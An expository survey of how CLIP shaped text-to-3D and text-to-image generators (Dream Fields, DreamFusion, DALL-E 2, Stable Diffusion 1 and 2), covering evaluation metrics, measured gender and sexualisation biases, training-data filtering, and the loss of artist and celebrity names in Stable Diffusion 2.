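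Jain and colleagues measured progress with CLIP R-Precision. A CLIP model that was not used to make the object matches a picture of it from a new angle to one caption in a list. The score is the share of objects matched correctly. On 153 captions from MS-COCO, a basic NeRF trained with the CLIP loss scored 31.4%. The score was 25.8% just before they added the transmittance term and 23.7% with the term alone. Random backgrounds raised it to 44.1%, a better network to 52.0% and the cube to 65.4%. The original photos scored 77.1%.

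They also varied which model they used to compute the loss and which they used to score the result. They used two CLIP models from OpenAI and LiT, a similar model trained on 3.6 billion other captioned images.

| Model used for the loss | Graded by CLIP B/32 (%) | Graded by CLIP B/16 (%) | Graded by LiT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 86.6 | 74.2 | 42.8 |
| CLIP B/16 | 59.8 | 93.5 | 35.6 |
| LiT | 59.5 | 66.7 | 88.9 |
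| None (real photos) | 77.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 |

Each model recognised objects optimised for it more reliably than real photos, but recognised objects optimised for other models less reliably than photos. Each optimisation therefore fitted the objects partly to the quirks of one model, much as Nichol and colleagues suspected of CLIP guidance.

The LiT column suggests that a second CLIP model is not a fully independent check either. OpenAI trained its two CLIP models on the same data, and objects made for one scored 60% to 74% with the other but only 36% to 43% with LiT. Part of that gap may come from LiT generally scoring rendered objects lower, because the objects made for LiT scored fairly well with both CLIP models.

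CLIP-Mesh (Khalid et al., 2022) optimises a mesh, a surface made of connected polygons, for CLIP similarity. Its R-Precision, measured with CLIP B/32, was 67.8%, close to the 68.3% for Dream Fields.

### Why DreamFusion replaced CLIP

Less than a year after Dream Fields, four of its five authors dropped CLIP from the loss. Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022) explain in *DreamFusion* that objects made with CLIP tended to lack realism and accuracy. They kept the NeRF and the random camera but used Imagen, Google's image diffusion model, to evaluate the pictures.

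Their method, score distillation sampling, renders a picture x from the NeRF, adds random noise ε and has Imagen predict that noise, given the prompt y. If the picture already looks like something Imagen would draw for the prompt, the prediction is close to the noise that the program added. Otherwise the difference indicates how the picture should change, and the program passes it on to the weights θ of the NeRF:

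$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Bigl[w(t)\,\bigl(\hat\epsilon(z_t;y,t)-\epsilon\bigr)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}\Bigr]$$

Here z<sub>t</sub> is the noised picture, t is the noise level and w(t) is a weight for that level. The prediction includes very strong classifier-free guidance. Imagen uses T5 as its text encoder, so CLIP isn't used to make the object. Each object took 15,000 steps and about an hour and a half to make.

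Poole and colleagues scored the results twice with CLIP R-Precision, once in colour and once with the colour removed to assess only the shape. For comparison, they rebuilt Dream Fields with their own, better 3D representation.

| | Colour (%) | Shape only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photos | 77.1 | – |
| Dream Fields, rebuilt | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DreamFusion | 75.1 | 42.5 |

In colour, the rebuilt Dream Fields scored higher than both DreamFusion and the photos. Without colour, its score was close to chance, which is 0.7% if the grader chooses among all 153 captions. The program had raised CLIP similarity almost entirely by colouring the surface to match the caption, while the shape underneath did not match. Such an object would be of little use in a video game, where players walk around it and the light changes.

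The comparison may exaggerate CLIP's fault, because DreamFusion has other features that improve shape. During training, it adds "front view", "side view" or "back view" to the prompt depending on the camera, varies the lighting and sometimes renders the object in plain white. When Poole and colleagues removed these features, the system scored highest in colour but produced a flat bulldog with several faces. Neither CLIP nor Imagen guarantees a sensible shape, since both were trained on flat pictures. Even the full system sometimes painted a whole scene on one flat surface, and its colours were often too strong.

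Still, replacing CLIP with a diffusion model changed the target. An image can have high CLIP similarity because it contains the features that distinguish its caption from others, even if it looks unrealistic. A diffusion model learns what whole images look like, so an implausible image scores poorly even if it contains everything in the prompt. This target is closer to what users want, but it still comes from a pretrained model. Poole and colleagues write that DreamFusion inherits any biases of Imagen, whose training data included LAION-400M and whose language model may have biases of its own.

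CLIP remained in use for evaluation, and later papers disagree on how well it works. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D* (2024) compared R-Precision with the share of objects that people judged to fit the prompt and found that the two correlate well. In the tests for *UniDream* (2023), however, Magic3D and MVDream had almost the same R-Precision, at 75.9% and 76.8%, while users picked them 10.5% and 32.1% of the time. These findings can both be true if users also care about qualities other than the match with the prompt. *Harnessing the Power of Training-Free Techniques in Text-to-2D Generation for Text-to-3D Generation* (2025) rejects the CLIP score as a measure of quality because an object's score can change considerably with the viewing angle.

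### Video

CLIP embeds one still image at a time. A program can apply it to video by averaging the similarity over the frames, but shuffling the frames does not change the average. CLIP similarity alone therefore cannot distinguish a person sitting down from a person standing up, or smooth motion from flicker. The order of the frames has to come from something else, such as a generator trained on video or a rule that each frame starts from the one before. VQGAN-CLIP can follow such a rule because it can start from an existing picture.

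CLIP contains information about how motion looks in a photo. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) made still images by maximising CLIP similarity, and the person came out blurred for the prompt "A person jumping in a park". In a video, this kind of loss could reward blur in every frame without producing a jumping motion.

Some early video projects combined CLIP with other signals. Music2Video, a 2022 system by Jang, Shin and Kim, makes music videos from both audio and text. Crowson and colleagues list it among the work that builds on VQGAN-CLIP.

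### Who appears in the results

Jain and colleagues acknowledge in one sentence that Dream Fields inherits harmful biases from the models it relies on. Their main measure, R-Precision, could not detect such a bias because it tests only whether CLIP can match a rendered image to its caption. If every figure made for "a nurse" were a woman, CLIP would pick the right caption just as easily, and perhaps more easily. DreamFusion's scores have the same limitation, so neither set of scores shows whether the 3D systems had demographic or sexualised defaults.

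Kazemi and colleagues measured such defaults in still images. Their method resembles VQGAN-CLIP without the VQGAN. It changes the pixels directly, using altered copies of the image and two simple penalties against noise. Because there is no trained generator, almost everything recognisable in the picture comes from CLIP. The researchers made 100 images per prompt and used another CLIP model to classify each as showing a man or a woman.

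For "A successful student in university", the model labelled 98 of the 100 images as men. It did the same for 96 images of a person with a high-paying job, 97 of a person with a low-paying job and 99 of a firefighter. It labelled every image of a nurse, a kindergarten teacher or a midwife as a woman. These associations are far stronger than the weak ones that Radford and colleagues found in the photos of members of Congress. Optimisation explains much of the difference. If a male face raises the similarity to "firefighter" by only a few thousandths, this will rarely change a classifier's output, but a program that searches for the highest similarity can end up drawing a man almost every time.

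The sorting is a weakness, because a CLIP model with the same associations might label any figure in a nurse's uniform as a woman. However, the model labelled all 100 images as men when the prompt specified a male nurse, so its labels did not depend on the occupation alone.

Kazemi and colleagues also replaced the CLIP model while keeping the method the same, which can separate CLIP's influence from other causes. Their prompts were the names of nine film and music stars, and they used the safety checker released with Stable Diffusion to flag images with sexual content. With OpenAI's CLIP, the checker flagged on average 66% of the images for the five women and 14% for the four men. The averages were 17% and 11% with an OpenCLIP model of the same size trained on LAION-2B, and 37% and 11% with one trained on LAION-400M. The gap between women and men appeared with all three models, but its size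 depended heavily on which model supplied the loss.

The checker is itself based on one of OpenAI's CLIP models, so images optimised for a closely related model may trigger it more easily. That could account for part of the difference between OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP, and may also explain why the checker flagged images for "A beautiful landscape" in all three attempts. The words closest to that prompt in CLIP's embedding space were harmless, but those closest to the finished image were mostly insults and sexual terms. Maximising similarity to a text may have moved the image's embedding outside the region where ordinary photos lie, to where the nearest words mean little.

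Kazemi and colleagues caution that the behaviour CLIP shows when a program optimises an image for it may not appear in its other uses. Dream Fields probably has similar defaults, since it optimises pictures for the same kind of score as their method. The caution matters more for systems that use CLIP only to encode the prompt.

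## DALL-E 2: generating images from CLIP image embeddings

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Unlike the programs that maximise CLIP similarity, it first generates the CLIP embedding that a suitable picture would have and then draws a picture to match. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, call the method unCLIP because it runs CLIP's image encoder in reverse. A stereotype can enter at either step, when the system generates the embedding or when it fills in what the embedding leaves open.

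### The prior and the decoder

Let x be a training image, y its caption and z the image's CLIP embedding. One network, the prior, learns which embeddings go with a caption. The other, the decoder, learns which images go with an embedding and, optionally, a caption. Together they give the probability of an image for a caption:

$$P(x|y) = P(x,z|y) = P(x|z,y)\,P(z|y)$$

The first step holds because CLIP always gives the same image the same embedding, so adding z to x adds no information. The second step is the product rule. If both networks were perfect, drawing z from the prior and then x from the decoder would reproduce the training data's mix of images for that caption.

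The prior's training limits how CLIP's stereotypes can affect the images. Suppose 70% of the training images captioned "nurse" show women. A perfect prior would generate embeddings of women 70% of the time, however strongly CLIP associates women with nursing, because it is trained to match the embeddings of actual images, not to raise their similarity to the word. CLIP's associations could then change the mix only through errors in the two networks or through steps that depart from plain sampling.

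Ramesh and colleagues did add such a step. Their prior generates two embeddings for each prompt and keeps the one more similar to CLIP's text embedding of that prompt. In the nurse example, 42% of these pairs would contain one woman and one man. The share of women would rise from 70% to 91% if the woman always had the higher similarity, and to 74% if she had it in 60% of the mixed pairs. Choosing between two embeddings selects much less strongly than adjusting a picture for hundreds of rounds, but it favours the same associations.

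The prior is itself a diffusion model, except that it removes noise from a vector instead of a picture. Its training loss is

$$L_{\text{prior}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert f_\theta(z^{(t)},t,y)-z\rVert^2\bigr]$$

Here z<sup>(t)</sup> is the embedding with noise of level t added, and f<sub>θ</sub> is the network that predicts the original z. The network also receives CLIP's text embedding of the caption. Ramesh and colleagues also tried an autoregressive prior, which predicts the embedding piece by piece. It needed more computing power to train and gave worse pictures.

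DALL-E 2's decoder is a modified version of GLIDE. It receives the CLIP embedding both through the signal for the noise level and as four extra vectors alongside those from GLIDE's own text encoder. The decoder generates a 64-by-64-pixel image, which two more networks enlarge to 1,024 by 1,024 without using the caption.

DALL-E 2 used a new CLIP model, larger than OpenAI's public ones. Ramesh and colleagues trained it on about 650 million images from the datasets of CLIP and the first DALL-E, then kept it frozen. They trained the other networks, including the prior and decoder, only on the DALL-E dataset of about 250 million images, because adding the noisier CLIP data had made the pictures worse. CLIP could therefore have learned associations from images that those networks were never trained on. OpenAI trained the public version of DALL-E 2 on different data from the research version, which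 *A Friendly Face* (2023) describes as a mixture of public and licensed images.

A simpler design would skip the prior and give the decoder CLIP's text embedding of the prompt. Ramesh and colleagues tested this with small models. When they put text embeddings into a decoder trained on image embeddings, the FID was 16.55, compared with 7.99 for the full system. The modality gap between text and image embeddings probably explains much of this difference. A decoder trained on text embeddings reached 9.16, and the prior's advantage over it was fairly small. People preferred the full system in 57.0% of comparisons on realism and 53.1% on fit with the caption, each with a margin of error of 3.1 points.

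### What the embedding keeps and loses

The embedding consists of 1,024 numbers, which Ramesh and colleagues compressed to 319 numbers with an average error below 1%. Even the decoder's small first picture has 12,288 colour values, so many different pictures must have nearly the same embedding. The decoder fills in details the embedding leaves out based on what was common in its own training images.

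Ramesh and colleagues showed what a CLIP image embedding contains by encoding an existing picture and decoding the embedding several times with different random noise. The embedding contains only what stays the same across these variations. Variations of a surrealist painting kept the clock and the style, and variations of a logo kept the overlapping strokes and colour gradients, while shapes and orientations changed. To reconstruct the original exactly, the decoder also needed the specific starting noise that leads to that picture.

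They also rebuilt pictures from compressed embeddings, using progressively more of the 319 components. One picture showed food and perhaps a container when rebuilt from only the first components, and tomatoes and a bottle when later ones were added. This fits the idea that CLIP's embeddings represent broad categories more strongly than details, although it doesn't show whether the early or late components encode a person's gender or race. OpenAI's earlier CLIP model recognised gender reliably in the FairFace test, which suggests that the compressed embeddings retain at least gender. If so, the prior usually determines whether a nurse is a woman before the decoder begins generating the image.

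Typographic attacks, in which someone sticks a written word on an object to make CLIP misclassify it, show that an embedding can contain more than the label CLIP assigns. With a note reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%. Yet when Ramesh and colleagues decoded the embedding, the decoder usually drew apples and never drew an iPod. A small difference in similarity can produce such a large difference in probability. At a temperature of 0.01, the two labels would differ by only about 0.085 in cosine similarity.

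The same caution applies to OpenAI's bias audit. If CLIP labels a boy's photo "suspicious person", the embedding probably still encodes a boy's face, and a decoder might draw an ordinary boy from it. The audit is therefore weak evidence of what DALL-E 2 would draw from a given photo's embedding. It is more relevant to the step in which CLIP's text embedding helps select an image embedding.

Text also directly influences the image in an editing method called text diffs. The program subtracts the text embedding of the current picture's description from that of a new description. It then rotates the image embedding partway towards the difference and decodes the result. This turned an adult lion into a cub and a Victorian house into a modern one. Edits to pictures of people could change more than the user asked for. If the difference between "a person" and "a nurse" in CLIP's text embeddings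 includes a shift towards women, the edit could also change the person's gender. The published examples show animals, a house and a landscape, so they don't test this.

DALL-E 2 can also rotate the embedding of one picture towards that of another. Decoding the embeddings in between gives pictures that blend the content and style of both. This is useful for editing, and it shows that the decoder will produce a mixture whenever the embedding encodes one.

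For the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube", unCLIP confused the colours more often than GLIDE did. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that the CLIP embedding records the colours and objects but not which colour belongs to which object. To check, they encoded pictures of such scenes and decoded them again. The colours still swapped, and in one picture the relative sizes of two objects changed. This test doesn't use the prior, so the prior can't be the cause. A possible explanation is that a training batch rarely contains two captions that differ only in which cube is red, so CLIP can do well in training without encoding the difference.

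The decoder could in principle have corrected the colours, because it also receives the caption through GLIDE's text encoder. Ramesh and colleagues kept this caption input for that reason but found that it helped little. The decoder may have learned to rely on the embedding, which was available in 90% of its training examples and describes the target picture far more fully than a caption does.

The system also spelled poorly, producing jumbled letters when asked for a sign saying "deep learning". The embedding may not record exact spelling, and the text encoding made the problem worse by splitting captions into chunks that hide individual letters. Ramesh and colleagues blamed the poor detail in crowded scenes, such as Times Square, on the decoder's low starting resolution rather than on CLIP.

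### Human comparisons with GLIDE

In the main evaluation, people compared images from unCLIP and GLIDE on realism, fit with the caption and diversity. To judge diversity, they saw two grids of 16 images made for the same MS-COCO caption and chose the more varied grid. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that unCLIP won, where 50% would be a tie.

| unCLIP version | Realism (%) | Fit with caption (%) | Diversity (%) |
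|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive prior | 47.1 ± 3.1 | 41.1 ± 3.0 | 62.6 ± 3.0 |
| Diffusion prior | 48.9 ± 3.1 | 45.3 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.8 |

The differences in realism between unCLIP and GLIDE are within the margin of error. GLIDE's images matched the captions better, as one would expect if the CLIP embedding loses some of the relations between objects. unCLIP's images were much more diverse, and it had a better FID on MS-COCO, 10.39 compared with 12.24 for GLIDE.

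unCLIP's gain in diversity is related to classifier-free guidance. As Ramesh and colleagues increased GLIDE's guidance scale for a prompt about a vase of roses, its pictures became more alike in colour, size and camera angle. In unCLIP, the embedding had already fixed these features, so stronger guidance of the decoder improved the lighting and shadows without changing the scene. Guiding the prior as well made the results worse. At a lower guidance scale, GLIDE could match unCLIP on realism and caption fit, but its images were still less diverse.

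This could also keep guidance from exaggerating stereotypes. If the prior determines gender and runs without guidance, guiding the decoder should leave the share of women among nurses almost unchanged. But the raters judged variety in general, and a grid of nurses can look varied even if all of them are women. Ramesh and colleagues called for more research into how the new architecture "changes how the model learns biases in training data".

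### Stereotyped defaults in the preview

OpenAI released the preview of DALL-E 2 with a system card, a document describing the system's risks and limitations. Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* reported that the card's examples for "CEO" showed only white-looking men in business suits, while those for "nurse" and "personal assistant" showed women. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) cited two more examples of bias from the card, for lawyers and flight attendants. Machine Learning Times reported that, in early tests by OpenAI and external testers it had invited, DALL-E 2 tended to draw white men by default and to sexualise women too much.

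These examples show that the defaults existed, but not how common they were for other prompts. In the passages Vice quotes, OpenAI attributes the defaults to the training data and "the way in which the model is trained". The second phrase could include CLIP, but it could equally refer to the data filters, whose effect OpenAI did measure.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a test of the classifiers OpenAI had trained to remove violent and sexual images from the training data. OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full data drew more men than women, while the one trained on the filtered data drew almost only men.

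GLIDE does not use a CLIP image embedding, so neither result depends on unCLIP's design. The first shows that a model can learn to draw mostly male CEOs from captioned images alone. The second shows that removing images can strengthen the default with nothing else changed. The two results are better evidence for the role of the data than anything OpenAI published is for the role of CLIP in DALL-E 2, but they don't rule out that CLIP added to the skew in the finished system.

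OpenAI suggested that the filter may have had this effect because the data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and because the classifiers were biased. Filtering did affect women more, since it made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in captions and "man" only 6%. But if the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would still have made up about 48% of their combined uses afterwards. That change is too small to explain by itself why almost all the generated CEOs became men. The filter may have removed a larger share of women from business pictures, or the generator may have exaggerated the difference.

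To undo the effect, OpenAI gave more weight to images of the kinds that the filter had removed most often. It trained a classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset and then weighted each remaining image by

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}|x)}{P(\text{filtered}|x)}$$

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4, so it counts four times in training. The classifier must not be too accurate, or it would learn the filter's rule. OpenAI wanted one that recognised only broad categories and built it on the embeddings of a small CLIP model. CLIP therefore helped determine which images got more weight to make up for the missing ones. If its embeddings had not distinguished women from men, the weights could not have restored the balance between them.

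The weights reduced the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" to about 1% each, and a model fine-tuned with them behaved much more like the one trained on unfiltered data. OpenAI intended only to match the unfiltered model, which also drew more male than female CEOs, and the weights did not correct that imbalance.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*. One aim was to reduce the bias against generating women, whose pictures the broad filters had disproportionately removed.

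### How OpenAI diversified the pictures

According to Vox, OpenAI at first gave only about 400 people access to DALL-E 2, as its external testers had recommended. Later in 2022, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, OpenAI announced a technique for handling prompts such as "firefighter" that describe a person without giving race or gender. It said the technique worked "at the system level" but did not explain the mechanism. According to a New Scientist report listed in the AI Incident Database, researchers noticed that DALL-E 2 seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to prompts.

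In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not give the starting or final percentage, so the increase could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The evaluation also measured whether users noticed diversity, not how closely the pictures matched any population.

An outside study, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), reports that DALL-E's pictures for occupations showed a range of skin tones and of masculine and feminine features, but that other stereotypes remained, including associations between race, nationality and wealth. One would expect this pattern from a fix that applies to prompts about people with no stated race or gender. If the system did add words to such prompts, it left the associations in the prior, the decoder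 and CLIP unchanged, and they could still affect images made from other kinds of prompts.

The fix also makes DALL-E 2 a poor source of evidence about CLIP. If the system produced a balanced set of firefighter pictures after the fix, the model itself might be balanced, or it might be stereotyped and receiving altered prompts. Only OpenAI could have run the original prompts without altering them.

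### Later generators of CLIP features

Other developers soon adopted the two-stage design. Kandinsky 2.1 (2023), from the Russian company Sber, also had a prior that generated CLIP image embeddings. Stability AI's Stable unCLIP, released the same year, was a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that accepted a CLIP image embedding along with the prompt, so users could make variations of a picture or connect a separate prior. Most leading generators in the following years used the prompt's vectors directly, without a CLIP image embedding.

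Researchers revived the idea in a different form in 2025. In Salesforce's BLIP3-o, a language model processes the prompt, a diffusion network generates CLIP image features, and another network turns them into a picture. Representation autoencoders use a frozen encoder such as SigLIP to turn each training image into a grid of vectors, and a decoder learns to turn the grid back into pixels. A diffusion model then learns to generate new grids. In 2026, researchers extended this approach to large text-to-image models. A grid keeps much more of the layout than DALL-E 2's single vector, so the decoder has to fill in less and is less likely to swap the colours of two cubes.

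Designs with a separate feature stage make it easier to examine where a stereotype comes from, though more detail alone doesn't settle the question. A tester can generate 1,000 sets of features for "nurse" and estimate the share of women before the decoder produces any images. If that share is already higher than in the training images, the skew arose in the first stage. Representation autoencoders also work with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. Training the same generator once with SigLIP and once with DINOv2, on the same captioned images, would show how much the encoder's own training on captions adds to the skew.

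## Stable Diffusion: a frozen CLIP text encoder and its replacement in version 2

Stable Diffusion uses CLIP to encode the prompt but, unlike DALL-E 2, does not generate CLIP image embeddings. In November 2022, three months after the first release, Stability AI replaced OpenAI's text encoder with one from LAION, and users found that the names of many artists and celebrities no longer worked in prompts. Stability AI also changed the training images in the same release, so comparing the two versions does not isolate what OpenAI's encoder had contributed.

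### From the prompt to the denoiser

The tokenizer splits the prompt "a photo of a black sheep" into six tokens, one per word. Rare words and names often take several. The tokenizer then adds a start marker and an end marker and fills the sequence up to 77 tokens. Version 1 fills it by repeating the end marker, here 69 times. The start marker and the first end marker leave room for at most 75 prompt tokens, and the standard program drops any beyond that.

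The text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 turns the 77 tokens into 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. *Magnet* (Zhuang, Hu and Gao, 2024) explains that each vector depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. In "black sheep", the vector for "sheep" can therefore reflect "black", but not vice versa. "Nurse" has the same vector in "a nurse who is a man" as in "a nurse who is a woman", and only the vectors from "man" or "woman" onward differ. The first end marker comes after the whole prompt, and CLIP's training compares its vector with images.

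For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the denoiser's compressed picture is a grid of 64 by 64 positions. In each cross-attention layer, it computes a query vector q for every position from the current state of the picture. From the prompt's vectors c it computes a key k and a value v for each token, using two matrices, W<sub>K</sub> and W<sub>V</sub>:

$$K = W_K\,c,\qquad V = W_V\,c$$

The layer then gives position i a weighted average of the values:

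$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here d is the length of the keys. The weight a<sub>ij</sub> is large when the query at position i matches the key of token j. If there were only three tokens and the exponents at some position were 2 for "sheep", 1 for "black" and 0 for "photo", the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the value for "sheep" would have the most effect there. A token's key determines where in the picture it has an effect, and its value determines what it adds. Training the denoiser sets both matrices.

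Zhuang and colleagues tested which vectors give an object its colour. They encoded prompts with and without a colour word and swapped some of the vectors before generating the picture. When they kept the word vectors from the prompt with the colour and took the end marker and padding from the prompt without it, the pictures looked realistic, but unusual combinations such as "black sheep" and "blue apple" lacked the colour. Much of a prompt's effect therefore depends on the end marker and padding, which seem to be filler.

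Padding vectors later in the sequence are also less similar to the first end marker, and the similarity fell faster for "blue apple" than for "red chair". Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the padding loses part of an unusual prompt, and that the denoiser then produces what was common in its training images, such as red apples. The padding might also lose "male" from a prompt for a male midwife, but the researchers tested colours, not gender.

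### What a frozen encoder fixes

Freezing the encoder fixes which prompts look alike to the denoiser. If two prompts have the vectors c₁ and c₂, their keys differ by

$$W_K\,c_1 - W_K\,c_2 = W_K\,(c_1 - c_2)$$

and their values by the same expression with W<sub>V</sub>. Training can find matrices that enlarge a small difference between prompts or remove a large one. No matrix can create a difference where the encoder gives identical vectors.

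*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many training images of a person Stable Diffusion needs before it can produce a likeness. LAION-2B-en, the English-language dataset used for version 1, has only 172 images of the actress Thandiwe Newton under that spelling. Celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04 for likeness, but she scored 0.26. The dataset has another 12,177 images of her as "Thandie Newton", and the encoder's vectors for the two spellings have a cosine similarity of 0.96. The denoiser could therefore apply what it had learned for one spelling to the other. This explanation fits her score well, although how unusual a similarity of 0.96 is depends on the typical figure for two unrelated names.

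The encoder contains no pictures, so it does not determine which images go with its vectors. The name of Greg Rutkowski, a game artist known for epic fantasy scenes, was among those that users of version 1 put in prompts most often. If every LAION image captioned with his name had shown a teapot, version 1 would have learned to draw teapots in response to his name. The look of his paintings must therefore have come from the denoiser's training images.

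CLIP could still have made Rutkowski's style easier to learn. If OpenAI's training had given his name a vector close to those of phrases such as "fantasy painting", the denoiser could have built on thousands of similar pictures by other people. With a less informative vector, it would have had to learn more from Rutkowski's own pictures.

Artist names generally worked well in version 1.5. *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (2023) tested this by generating pictures from prompts of the form "Artwork from" plus a name, then having CLIP choose the artist from 73 labels. CLIP chose correctly for 81.0% of the pictures, but it identified only 8.6% of invented names. Using CLIP to identify the artists is a weakness of the test, because CLIP may share associations with the text encoder that helped produce the pictures.

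### Version 2.0 and its reception

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* states that the new text encoder, OpenCLIP ViT-H, "greatly improves the quality of the generated images". LAION developed the encoder with support from Stability AI. Its vectors have 1,024 numbers instead of 768, so they don't fit the old W<sub>K</sub> and W<sub>V</sub>. According to its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, Stability AI trained a new denoiser from scratch on different images. Version 2.1 followed in December with the same encoder.

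| | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | OpenCLIP ViT-H |
| Numbers per vector | 768 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Denoiser | 860 million parameters | 865 million parameters, new | version 2.0's, trained further |
| Training images | from LAION-2B-en | from LAION-5B | from LAION-5B |
| Filter for adult content | none | strict | looser |

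Users noticed the losses at once. Many had added Rutkowski's name to prompts simply to get better fantasy art, and Willison (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results* that this no longer worked. He found that a negative prompt, a second text that names things to keep out of the picture, did work very well. In the usual implementation, the negative prompt's vectors replace the blank condition in classifier-free guidance, which then moves the picture away from the negative prompt as well as towards the main one. Willison's example combined "cyberpunk forest by Salvador Dali" with the negative prompt "trees, green".

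On Reddit and Discord, users complained of censorship. One asked, in a comment quoted by Artnet News, "What happened to being a snapshot of the internet?" According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the company had removed sexual images from the training data because a model that could draw both children and pornography might produce images of child abuse. He wrote that prompts naming artists or celebrities failed because of the new encoder, and that Stability AI had not removed artists or restricted their names: "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not." Anyone who wanted them back would have to add them by fine-tuning.

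According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*, however, Stability AI deleted the names of famous modern artists from the captions but kept their pictures. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, considers it reasonable to assume that the company wanted to avoid lawsuits. If Mostaque is right, the loss was accidental, because Stability AI had never chosen which names worked in version 1 and lost them when it replaced the text encoder that made them work.

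### Testing Mostaque's explanation

Mostaque can't be literally right that LAION lacks celebrities and artists. Verma and colleagues counted 12,349 images of Thandiwe Newton, under two spellings of her name, and about 213,000 for Van Gogh in LAION-2B-en. Version 1's denoiser had also learned what celebrities and paintings look like from LAION images. Celebrities and artists may, however, have made up a larger share of OpenAI's data. OpenAI collected up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each of its search phrases. If Newton's name was one of them, as many as one in 20,000 of OpenAI's pairs could have shown her, compared with about one in 186,000 in LAION-2B-en. Outsiders can't check this without OpenAI's data.

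The filter is enough to explain why version 2 draws nudity badly. Stability AI discarded images that a LAION classifier scored above 0.1 for likelihood of being unsafe, a threshold the model card calls conservative. A denoiser that has seen hardly any nudes will draw them badly with any text encoder. The classifier uses CLIP embeddings, so CLIP still influenced what version 2 could draw, even without OpenAI's text encoder.

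Either the dataset filter or the change of encoder could explain why celebrities disappeared. The filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), because it also removed many harmless pictures. It may often have mistakenly removed photographs of film stars in evening dresses on the red carpet. It would have removed fewer pictures by artists of landscapes or castles, so the encoder is a more likely cause of the loss of artists' names than of celebrities' names.

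Version 2.1 provides a second comparison because it keeps the same encoder as version 2. Stability AI trained the 768-pixel model for another 55,000 steps with the strict filter and then for 155,000 steps with the threshold raised from 0.1 to 0.98. The company announced that version 2.1 "brings back many of the old prompts", with better pictures of people and pop culture and "much better" results for many art styles. If the company is right, the encoder did not cause all the losses, and at least some came from the images or from too little training.

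This evidence comes from a company promoting its product, and the announcement doesn't name any artist whose style returned. The sample pictures are also hard to compare because, according to their captions, some were made with CLIP guidance and others without it. Still, the improvement fits Mostaque's advice to restore artists' styles by fine-tuning. If that works with the encoder frozen, OpenCLIP's vectors for the artists' names must differ enough for a denoiser to learn their styles.

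### The closest thing to a controlled comparison

Stability AI's announcements and model card include no controlled comparison of the two encoders on the same training images. Verma and colleagues came closest by measuring finished versions of Stable Diffusion. They generated 1,000 pictures for each name in four groups of 400 people or art styles. A face-recognition model or a model of artistic style then compared these pictures with the training images. For each group, an algorithm found what they call the imitation threshold, the number of training images at which the likeness suddenly rises.

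| | Versions 1.1 and 1.5 | Version 2.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 364 | 527 | 45% |
| Politicians | 234 | 369 | 58% |
| Classical art | 112 | 185 | 65% |
| Modern art | 198 | 241 | 22% |

Version 2.1 needed more images in every group. Verma and colleagues attribute the difference to the text encoder and point out that versions 1.1 to 1.5 all had nearly the same threshold for politicians. But those five versions had the same encoder and similar training data, so we can't tell from their similar thresholds which of the two matters.

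Filtering could produce the same pattern even if the new encoder is no worse. Verma and colleagues treated LAION-5B as the training set of version 2.1, but Stability AI used only a filtered part of it. If the filters removed 31% of each celebrity's images, someone with 527 images in the full dataset would have had 364 in training, which is the threshold for version 1. Matching version 1 in the other categories would require removing 37% of the images for politicians, 39% for classical art and 18% for modern art. It would be a coincidence, though, if filtering accounted for everything in the table.

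The figures also fit poorly with the idea that OpenCLIP mainly lacks celebrities and modern artists. The threshold rose less for celebrities than for politicians, and least for modern art, the group users complained about most. The figures also count against the claim that Stability AI deleted modern artists' names from its captions. If it had removed them from every caption, version 2.1 probably would not have learned to imitate these artists from a few hundred images. Stability AI may have removed only some names, such as Rutkowski's, but The Algorithmic Bridge describes a complete removal.

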